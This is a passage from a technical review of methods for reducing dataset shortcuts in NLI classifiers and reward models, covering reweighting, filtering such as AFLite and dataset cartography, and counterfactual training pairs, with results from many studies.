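Most differences on HANS between methods with and without a named bias are no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Bias experts did best, but their accuracy fell back to 67.9% without their two new features, the yes-or-no split and the special weights. The methods without a named bias tended to lose slightly more accuracy on MultiNLI, perhaps because a general weak model solves more examples than an overlap model and so leaves the main model less to learn from.

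Naming the bias helped more clearly in the mixed-capacity study. On MultiNLI's hard subset, BERT scored 75.6% after ordinary training, 77.6% with the joint method and 79.8% when corrected with a hypothesis-only model. But the hypothesis-only correction lowered its score on ordinary MultiNLI data by seven points, compared with one point for the joint method.

HANS tests only for word overlap, so these results cannot show whether the methods removed biases nobody knew about. Transfer to other datasets is better evidence. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularization on four other NLI test sets. Targeting word overlap raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average but lowered it on two of the sets. Using the briefly trained model instead raised accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average. These gains are encouraging but small.

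### Upweighting the first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure that ignores the weak model's probabilities:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited time.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Include several copies of each of these examples in a new training set.
4. Train a second model on that set.

They divided MultiNLI into six groups, by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The worst group was neutral pairs with negation. They used group DRO and Learning from Failure for comparison. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group during training, so it requires the group of each training example. Learning from Failure trains two models together and gives more weight, in training the first, to examples that are already easy for it.

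| Method | Groups known during training | MultiNLI average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Just Train Twice closed about half of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but its average accuracy was almost four points lower than ordinary training's. Across the four datasets in the study, it closed 75% of the gap.

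The errors may have been a poor guide on MultiNLI. The worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the errors. Since the errors included 67% of that group, the first model must have got about 30% of all training examples wrong. Some errors from other groups were useful too, such as contradictions without negation, but most of the extra weight went to examples outside the worst group.

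### Easy examples can be easy for good reasons

A correction backfires if the weak model has learned part of the intended task. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, when the researchers increased the weak network from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the main model's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing. On HANS, it got only 3% of the entailments right but 97% of the non-entailments, so a researcher who looked only at the non-entailments would have thought it the best model.

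The mixed-capacity researchers had similar trouble when they trained their small model first and froze it. The main model always did poorly, sometimes barely better than guessing, and they concluded that the small model had learned far more than the bias. Training the two together worked better, but not when both had the same capacity.

Some simple patterns are also worth keeping. In visual question answering, a question that begins "How many" calls for a number, whatever the image shows. The mixed-capacity method therefore has an optional step for such tasks, in which the small model rules out very unlikely answers at test time and the large model chooses among the rest. This raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4% on a test set whose distribution of answers differs from that of the training set. With this step, the small model remains part of the final system.

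The opposite problem is a bias that a weak model cannot learn. For example, a reward model may favour the writing style of a particular language model, but a small network might not recognize that style, so its errors would reveal nothing about the bias.

### Choosing settings without knowing the bias

Developers need to decide how weak the weak model should be and how strongly to correct for it. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them on a validation set to choose the training time and the number of copies. The labels made a large difference on Waterbirds, an image set where waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Accuracy on the worst group was 86.7% when they chose the settings by that group's validation accuracy, but 62.5% when they used average accuracy. Ordinary training, tuned for the worst group, reached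 72.6%.

The validation set could be small, since 119 labelled images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone had to know that the background was the problem before labelling them. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that, without group labels for choosing the model, Just Train Twice beat ordinary training on only one of four datasets, a simple handwritten-digit recognition task.

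Utama and colleagues chose their settings using only the training data. They looked for a weak model that got 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples right and gave more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. The average confidence of such a model exceeds its accuracy by at least 14 points. Xiong and colleagues' work on calibration suggests that this overconfidence would lead to overcorrection, which may help explain the losses on MultiNLI and why annealing reduced them.

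The 60% to 70% rule would be hard to apply to preference data. In natural language inference, which has three labels, a model with that accuracy is far better than guessing and far worse than BERT. Guessing between two responses is already right 50% of the time, and the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT and Stack reached only 61.5% and 70%. A "weak" reward model chosen by this rule could therefore be as good as the main model, and the 41-million-parameter network was harmful for that reason.

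Bias experts also lose much of their advantage when there are only two labels, because splitting the task into yes-or-no questions then adds nothing. Jeon and colleagues give this as the reason for their small gain on PAWS. The special weights remain, but they treat one label as the target. In a preference pair, the labels only mark the better response's position, so neither is a meaningful target.

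### Noisy labels look like counterexamples

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 preference pairs, and a weak reward model has learned only to choose the longer response. In 50 pairs, the shorter response is better and the annotator chose it. These are the counterexamples a developer hopes to find. In another 200, the longer response is better but the annotator chose the shorter one by mistake.

| Kind of pair | Number | Share of data | Share of the weak model's errors | Share if errors count three times |
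|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better and chosen | 750 | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Shorter response is better and chosen | 50 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Longer response is better, shorter one chosen | 200 | 20% | 80% | 40% |

The weak model gets 250 pairs wrong, but only one in five of them is a useful counterexample, and the rest are mislabeled. Weighting all 250 more heavily doesn't change that ratio. To make length useless for predicting the label, a developer would have to count each of these pairs three times, so that the shorter response wins as often as the longer one. Wrong labels would then make up 40% of the weighted data instead of 20%.

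If only 5% of the labels were wrong, half of the weak model's errors would be useful. The result also depends on the kind of labelling mistake. If careless annotators tend to choose the longer response, the weak model agrees with their wrong labels, and the correction gives those pairs less weight. The problem comes from random mistakes and mistakes that favour the shorter response.

An experiment on Waterbirds suggests that the mix of groups in the error set matters more than the particular examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced every error with a random example from the same group, accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points. An error set of mostly mislabeled examples would therefore probably help little, even if it contained nearly all the counterexamples.

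Some evidence from preference data suggests that difficult pairs are less useful. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes reward models trained separately on robust, ambiguous and non-robust pairs from HH-RLHF, where another study estimated that 39% of the labels are wrong. The models learned faster and generalized better from the robust pairs. But robust pairs may also be the ones that fit the dataset's shortcuts, and learning those shortcuts would raise a model's score on an ordinary test set.

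### Has anyone tried this on reward models?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a small or briefly trained model in this way to debias a text-only reward model. The closest case is *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which studied reward models that score answers about images. It trained models with an 8-billion-parameter backbone on three datasets. Average accuracy was 91.4% on test pairs from the same dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The images contributed little to same-dataset accuracy, which fell by only 1.2 points when they were removed from both training and testing.

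Li and colleagues then used a text-only reward model to identify pairs on which text shortcuts fail, and gave those pairs more weight when training the full model. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. They did not have to name the misleading text features. Length was only part of the problem, since the text-only models remained accurate when the chosen and rejected responses were balanced by length.

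This is a large gain, but the text-only model has the same backbone as the main model and is weak only because it isn't given the image. It is a partial-input baseline, and using one requires knowing which part of the input a model might neglect. The labels may also be more accurate than usual, because the rejected responses in one of the datasets are correct answers with errors added on purpose.

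Other recent methods find the pairs to reweight without using a weak model's errors. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits responses in ways that should preserve their meaning and measures how much the current reward model's preference shifts. Pairs with large shifts get less weight. A mislabeled pair doesn't automatically gain weight, but someone has to choose the edits, and that choice determines which shortcuts the method can detect.

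*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) measures how each training pair affects the loss on RM-Bench and weights the pair accordingly. Accuracy on the Hard level rose by 14.2 points while overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the other two levels must have lost a similar amount in total. The weights came from a 9-billion-parameter model but also worked for 2- and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family. However, the method needs a benchmark that already reveals the bias, much as Just Train Twice needs a labelled validation set.

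*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the naming of biases. It generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, picks out those that describe a bias, and adds the biased feature to rejected responses, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then trains on the edited pairs with the usual loss. A developer doesn't have to guess the bias in advance and can read the explanation to decide whether the feature is a bias before training against it.

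## Does removing easy examples from the training data help?

In NLI, removing easy examples can help if enough of them remain. Models trained on a well-chosen third of a dataset often did better out of distribution than models trained on all of it, with little loss of in-distribution accuracy. For reward models, the evidence is mixed, partly because preference pairs that look difficult may be mislabeled.

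### Filtering with AFLite

Reweighting gives easy examples less influence, while filtering removes them completely. The best-known filter for NLI is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of fill-in-the-blank commonsense questions. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and set those examples aside.
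2. Use this model to turn every remaining pair into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding.
3. Split the remaining pairs at random 64 times. Each time, train a linear classifier on the embeddings of 50,000 pairs and predict the labels of the rest.
4. Give each pair a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, provided the scores are at least 0.75.
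6. Repeat from step 3 until the dataset reaches a target size or too few pairs score 0.75.

For example, a pair that was held out 58 times and classified correctly 55 times scores 0.95, so the procedure is likely to remove it. Repeating the removal matters because a pattern can become less predictive once some of its examples are gone. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a dataset made by removing the most predictable pairs in one pass with a single model, and 62.6% on a dataset of the same size made by the full procedure.

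Le Bras and colleagues first tested their filtering method on artificial data, where the correct rule was a circular boundary between two classes and extra features revealed the class of 75% of the points. In the version with the clearest boundary, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. The accuracy of a classifier that could learn the circle fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

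They then cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000 and compared training on those pairs with training on a random 182,000. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS, NLI Diagnostics and the stress tests, averaged over five runs. NLI Diagnostics contains handwritten examples sorted by the reasoning they require, and the stress tests target known weaknesses of NLI models.

| Test | All data | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
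|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The gains on HANS are large, especially compared with random removal. On the other two collections, filtering changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points relative to training on the full data. The HANS figures cover only the non-entailment cases. The filtered dataset has many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so the model may have learned to answer "neutral" more often, which counts as correct on these cases. Accuracy on the entailment half of HANS would show whether this happened.

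A stricter AFLite filter left 92,000 SNLI pairs, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The lower score was measured on a filtered test set, so it reflects how difficult the remaining examples are, not how much accuracy a model trained on them would lose on ordinary SNLI. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite kept many examples with debatable labels. For example, the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" is labeled neutral.

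Doubtful labels can also be easy to predict. AFLite removed a pair whose premise describes a dog catching a treat and whose hypothesis is "The cat is not catching a treat." The pair is labeled a contradiction, although the premise does not mention a cat. The word "not" probably made that label easy to predict.

### Mapping a dataset by how a model learns it

Dataset cartography looks at the main model's own training instead of the predictions of simple classifiers. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to each example's true label after every epoch, meaning every pass through the training data. If $p_e$ is this probability after epoch $e$ and there are $E$ epochs, the two coordinates of the map are

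$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \hat\mu)^2}.$$

The mean $\hat\mu$ is the model's confidence in the true label, and the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ is its variability. Here are three invented examples.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Probability of the label, epochs 1 to 5 | Mean | Spread | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
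| A man plays guitar on a stage. | Nobody is playing music. | Contradiction | 0.85, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Easy |
| A woman carries an umbrella down a street. | It is raining. | Neutral | 0.30, 0.80, 0.25, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.26 | Ambiguous |
| Two boys kick a ball in a park. | The boys are outdoors. | Contradiction | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Hard |

The third label is wrong, and the model never learns it. But the map alone can't distinguish this pair from a correctly labeled one that the model keeps getting wrong by following a shortcut, because both could have the same coordinates.

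Most SNLI examples are easy, meaning that a model consistently gives the correct label a high probability during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on a third of each dataset, choosing the examples whose correct label had the lowest mean probability across epochs (hard), those where that probability varied most (ambiguous), or a random sample. One of the datasets, QNLI, was made from SQuAD, and its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. For out-of-distribution tests, they used NLI Diagnostics for SNLI and MultiNLI, an adversarial version of SQuAD for QNLI, and a separate set of pronoun puzzles for WinoGrande.

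| Dataset and test | All data | Random third | Hard third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, in-distribution | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| SNLI, out-of-distribution | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI, in-distribution | 90.2% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| MultiNLI, out-of-distribution | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI, in-distribution | 93.7% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.8% |
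| QNLI, out-of-distribution | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| WinoGrande, in-distribution | 79.7% | 73.3% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| WinoGrande, out-of-distribution | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |

Models trained on the ambiguous third scored about two points higher than models trained on the full data on all four out-of-distribution tests, and at most one point lower in-distribution. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs, while those for the other two datasets are averages, so the small differences on SNLI and MultiNLI are less certain. On WinoGrande, training on a third chosen by AFLite gave 76.8% in-distribution and 86.6% out-of-distribution, better than a random third but worse than the ambiguous one. Training on the easiest third gave worse results than a random third on both tests.

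Training still needed some easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, the model did no better than guessing, although a random 17% was enough to learn from. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed the problem, but replacing too many lowered accuracy again.

To find out how many hard examples had wrong labels, the researchers reversed 1% of WinoGrande's labels and trained a small classifier to recognize the reversed examples by their low confidence. They applied the same procedure to SNLI, where it flagged about 15,000 of roughly 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

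Even if all the flagged examples were in SNLI's hard third, they would make up less than a tenth of it. This may be why training on the hard third worked about as well as training on everything.

### New artifacts and lost lessons

Gururangan and colleagues raised two objections to filtering in 2018. The first was that removing easy examples also removes information the model should learn. For example, an easy entailment that replaces "dog" with "animal" teaches the model that dogs are animals. The second was that filtering can replace one artifact with another. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear only in neutral and entailment examples, so the model can use it to rule out contradiction. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead.

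Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) developed a related idea in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task requiring real language understanding, no single feature, such as one word, should predict the label by itself. With three equally common labels, a word should occur with each label a third of the time. If a word occurs in $n$ examples and a share $\hat p$ of them has a given label, a standard test of this is

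$$z = \frac{\hat p - 1/3}{\sqrt{(1/3)(2/3)/n}}.$$

Values of $z$ far from zero are unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "no", and 800 are contradictions, 100 neutral and 100 entailments. For contradiction, $z$ is 31. Deleting all 800 contradictions changes it to −10, so "no" is still an artifact, but it now predicts that the label is not contradiction. Deleting only 700 leaves 100 examples of each label and brings $z$ to zero.

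Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words isn't enough, because combinations of words can still predict the label. Suppose a dataset has two labels, and a hypothesis is an entailment exactly when it contains one of two words but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, neither word predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it. Balancing every combination of words would remove what the model is supposed to learn, because the meaning of a sentence also depends on combinations, such as "not good". They add that balancing can discard useful world knowledge.

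Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that filtering can hide biases without making models robust to them. They propose keeping the biased examples in the training data, or even increasing their share, and testing on examples where the biases give wrong answers. A debiasing method then has to overcome the biases to do well. This setup is meant for comparing methods, so a developer who wants the best possible model may still prefer cleaner data.

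The warning about new artifacts applies to length in preference data. Suppose the longer response wins in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Removing 200 of those 600 makes length uninformative, but removing 300 leaves the shorter response winning in 400 of the remaining 700 pairs. A reward model could then learn to prefer short answers. Mao and colleagues' gentler alternative orders pairs by prompt-free gap, which postpones pairs that the responses alone make easy instead of deleting them.

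### Deleting formatted responses

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested a simple data filter on reward models with an 8-billion-parameter backbone. They deleted every UltraFeedback pair in which a response contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the pairs.

Removing easy examples was compared with a method that kept all the data and trained two scores at once. Training penalized correlation with formatting in one score and rewarded it in the other. Only the score less dependent on formatting was meant for later use.

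The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical response; the ideal is 50%. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, excluding pairs where only one response had bold text or a list.

| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
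| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| All pairs, two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the format bias but lowered accuracy by four to eight points in every category. The two-score method removed nearly as much bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues blame the smaller dataset for the lower accuracy, but they did not test this by randomly deleting 57% of the pairs. The filter may also have removed certain kinds of prompts, since people often want lists in answers to practical questions.

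The filter was also much cruder than AFLite. It deleted pairs in which the formatted response lost, which are the counterexamples needed to train a reward model. It also deleted pairs in which both responses had lists, even though the format may have made no difference there.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted the formatted pairs, but the bias returned when they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of a response always beat the plain one.

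| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

They added bold pairs and list pairs in separate experiments. In both cases, a few hundred pairs at most were enough to create a strong bias, so a filter that misses that many biased pairs could leave much of the bias in place. In ordinary data, 0.7% of biased pairs might not have the same effect. Here the filter had removed all other evidence about formatting, so nothing in the training data contradicted the new pairs.

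Without any added pairs, the model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues also take as evidence that filtering leaves some bias behind. That evidence is weak because the test had only 200 pairs per format and the filtered model in the other experiment scored 49.0%.

### Are hard preference pairs informative or mislabeled?

Most hard examples in SNLI seem to have usable labels, but the same may not be true of preference data. An estimated 39% of HH-RLHF pairs are mislabeled, so the third that a reward model finds hardest could consist entirely of mislabeled pairs, even if the model had learned the correct preferences. Training only on those pairs would teach the wrong preferences.

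Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, nevertheless found that hard pairs were useful. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a score for each response,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

which is high if DPO made the response more likely. They used an existing DPO model to compute the gap between the chosen and the rejected response in each pair, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and trained reward models with a 2-billion-parameter backbone on them. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

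| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Training on the hardest tenth worked better than training on a random tenth on all four datasets, but better than training on the full data only on SHP. On Skywork, using the hardest tenth instead of the full data lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%, although a random tenth did almost as badly. Negative gaps count as the smallest, so the selection starts with pairs that the DPO model ranks in the opposite order from their labels. If these were mostly labeling errors, the hardest tenth should have done worse than a random one. It did better even on SHP, where another study estimated that nearly half the labels are wrong. This casts doubt on that estimate or on the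 idea that wrong labels end up among the hard pairs.

Keeping only a random 10% of UltraFeedback's pairs lowered the score by 3.7 points. Deleting the formatted pairs lowered Zhang and colleagues' scores by about six points on average, even though they kept 43% of the pairs. The backbones and test sets differ, but the comparison suggests that the format filter did more harm than the loss of data alone would explain.

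Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that removing hard pairs, rather than easy ones, improved results. To measure difficulty, they trained DPO models on one half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half, repeating this until every pair had three measurements. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, was 28.9%, up from 12.5% when trained on all pairs. With a correction for length, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1%.

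Gao and colleagues think hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In their experiments on a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This did not help, so they concluded that labeling errors were not the main cause. But this result only makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong.

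Gao and colleagues also report that their method tends to favor longer responses, and the win rate rose more without the length correction than with it. If longer responses usually win in the training data, pairs in which the shorter response wins will have a high loss, and the filter will remove them. Such a method could therefore improve a chatbot's benchmark scores while making its length bias worse.

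The two studies reach different conclusions even when both use UltraFeedback and DPO. In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments, the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback did as well as the full dataset on the length-corrected measure, at 18.4%. One possible reason is the model used to measure difficulty. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on UltraFeedback itself, so it would tend to rate pairs as difficult when they contradicted that dataset's patterns. A model trained on other data would share fewer of those patterns. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) agrees with Gao and colleagues that ordinary DPO learns less from hard pairs, but argues for training on them differently instead of discarding them.

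All three studies rank pairs by a single number, so they can't separate ambiguous pairs from consistently hard ones as cartography does. A pair with a gap near zero may be a close call, while a large negative gap more likely comes from a wrong label or a strong shortcut. Cartography would need several measurements of each pair, but reward models often train for only one epoch, and Verhoeven and colleagues' models got worse on new pairs when trained for longer. Developers could instead measure each pair at several points within an epoch. To learn whether the hard pairs are mislabeled, they would still have to relabel a sample without seeing the original choices, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did for SNLI.

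## Do counterfactual training pairs generalize?

Counterfactual training pairs mostly did not generalize in NLI. Models trained on hand-edited examples did no better on new data than models trained on the same number of ordinary examples, and sometimes did worse. For reward models, training on edited pairs has clearly reduced some of the targeted biases, but few of the studies include the comparisons that exposed the problem in NLI.

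A counterfactual pair consists of two examples that differ by one deliberate edit. Because the editor decides which features should affect the label, the edit adds information that filtering and reweighting can't get from the existing dataset.

### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

| Task | Original | Edit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | "Students are inside of a lecture hall." / "Students are indoors." | The hypothesis becomes "Students are on the soccer field." | Changes from entailment to contradiction |
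| NLI | The same | The hypothesis becomes "Students are indoors and false is not true." | Stays entailment |
| Preferences | "Which planet is the largest?" Chosen: "Jupiter." Rejected: "Saturn." | The prompt becomes "Which planet is the second largest?" | "Saturn." is now the better answer |
| Preferences | The same | The rejected response becomes "Great question! The answer is Saturn." | "Jupiter." is still the better answer |

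Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the two kinds of edit address opposite faults. Edits that change the label make a model more sensitive to details that matter, while edits that keep the label make it less sensitive to irrelevant ones. The odd phrase in the second row comes from the NLI stress tests, where it catches models that treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

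Researchers also use edited examples for testing. A contrast set adds slightly changed versions of existing test examples, usually with a different correct label, to check whether a model still predicts the correct label. HANS, by contrast, builds its examples from templates. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts write contrast sets for a range of datasets. Most sets took one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. A few hundred edits may be enough to reveal a weakness, but a model trained on them may learn to handle only those edits.

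### Rewriting SNLI by hand

The best-known edited training set for NLI comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They built it as follows:

1. Sample 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with the three labels equally common.
2. Ask crowd workers to rewrite the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, without unnecessary changes.
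3. Ask workers to do the same with the premise, leaving the original hypothesis alone.
4. Have three other workers check each new label.

After the checks, 1,666 original pairs remained for training. With four edited versions of each, the training set had about 8,300 pairs. Three of the five versions share a hypothesis but have different labels, so the hypothesis alone should be much less useful for predicting the label. A hypothesis-only network trained on this data scored 44.0% on ordinary SNLI, compared with 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Always giving the most common label scored 34.7%.

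The next table gives BERT's accuracy when it saw both sentences.

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| All of SNLI (500,000 pairs) | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With training sets of equal size, training on the edits raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on ordinary SNLI by four. But workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions, so the edited test sets are in-distribution for a model trained on edits. The gain could come partly from learning how these workers edit.

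Kaushik and colleagues had better evidence from a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Workers rewrote 1,700 reviews to reverse the verdict. BERT trained on the originals and the rewrites scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Training on the same number of ordinary film reviews gave 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%.

The corresponding test for NLI had a different result. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 1,700 originals alone, on all 8,300 originals and edits, or on random samples of 8,300 SNLI pairs, and tested the models on MultiNLI. Models trained on the originals and edits did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on the random samples.

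Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits helped mainly by adding more varied text. The edited training set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, about twice as many as the originals alone but only 70% as many as an ordinary sample of equal size. On the stress test with "and false is not true", the model trained on the edits did worse than the models trained on the originals alone or on the ordinary sample. Editing an example also takes workers about as long as writing a new one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

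### Edits that cover too little

Joshi and He explain these failures with a simple linear model. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each training example has three features, all equal to the label plus noise with standard deviation 1. Features A and B are reliable, and the third is a shortcut that predicts the label only in the training data.

If an edit reverses the label and changes the useful features A and B to match, the shortcut feature stays the same. The shortcut therefore occurs equally often with both labels across the originals and the edits, and the model learns to ignore it. But if editors change only A, then B also stays the same when the label changes, so the model learns to ignore B too.

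The table works this out for a model fitted by least squares with unlimited data.

| Training data | Weights on A, B and the shortcut | Accuracy if the shortcut holds | If it is pure noise | If it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| Edits to A and B | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Edits to A only | 0.50, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The incomplete edits remove the shortcut completely, but the model does worse than one trained without edits except on test data where the shortcut is reversed. A challenge set that reverses the shortcut would therefore show a 12-point gain and would not reveal the loss of feature B.

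To see whether this happens with real edits, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Replaced phrases | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
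|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on examples edited by replacing words helped with other word replacements but hurt on all five other types of edit. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many kinds of change. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Adding more edits of the same types helped less. Edited data worked better than ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, perhaps because the workers who wrote the edits kept making the same kinds of change.

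The edits also made two familiar artifacts worse. "No" was among the ten words that workers inserted most often when they rewrote a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction, so negation predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in SNLI. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, models trained on the edited data scored 55.7%, while models trained on ordinary data scored 63.3%. High word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment.

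These problems come from the edits, so any later study should check whether the same amount of ordinary data would have helped as much, whether the model also improves on biases that nobody edited, and whether the editing process leaves artifacts of its own.

### Pairing prompts with other prompts' answers

For reward models, the cheapest counterfactuals need no rewriting. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combine each prompt with responses to two other prompts from the dataset and label the new pairs by rule:

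- If only one response was written for the prompt, it wins, even if annotators rejected it in its original pair.
- If neither response was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie, and the model should give each response a probability of 50%.

If the prompt asks for the largest planet, the wrong but relevant answer "Saturn" ranks above a perfect explanation of how to boil an egg, and two egg recipes tie because both are irrelevant. Mao and colleagues' prompt swaps left the gap between two irrelevant answers unspecified, and the rule that irrelevant answers tie sets it to zero.

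Each original pair yields eight new pairs of the first kind and six of the second. In the full set of new pairs, every response wins four times and loses four times, so its length or formatting alone cannot predict the outcome. To limit the data, the researchers took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. The training data still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

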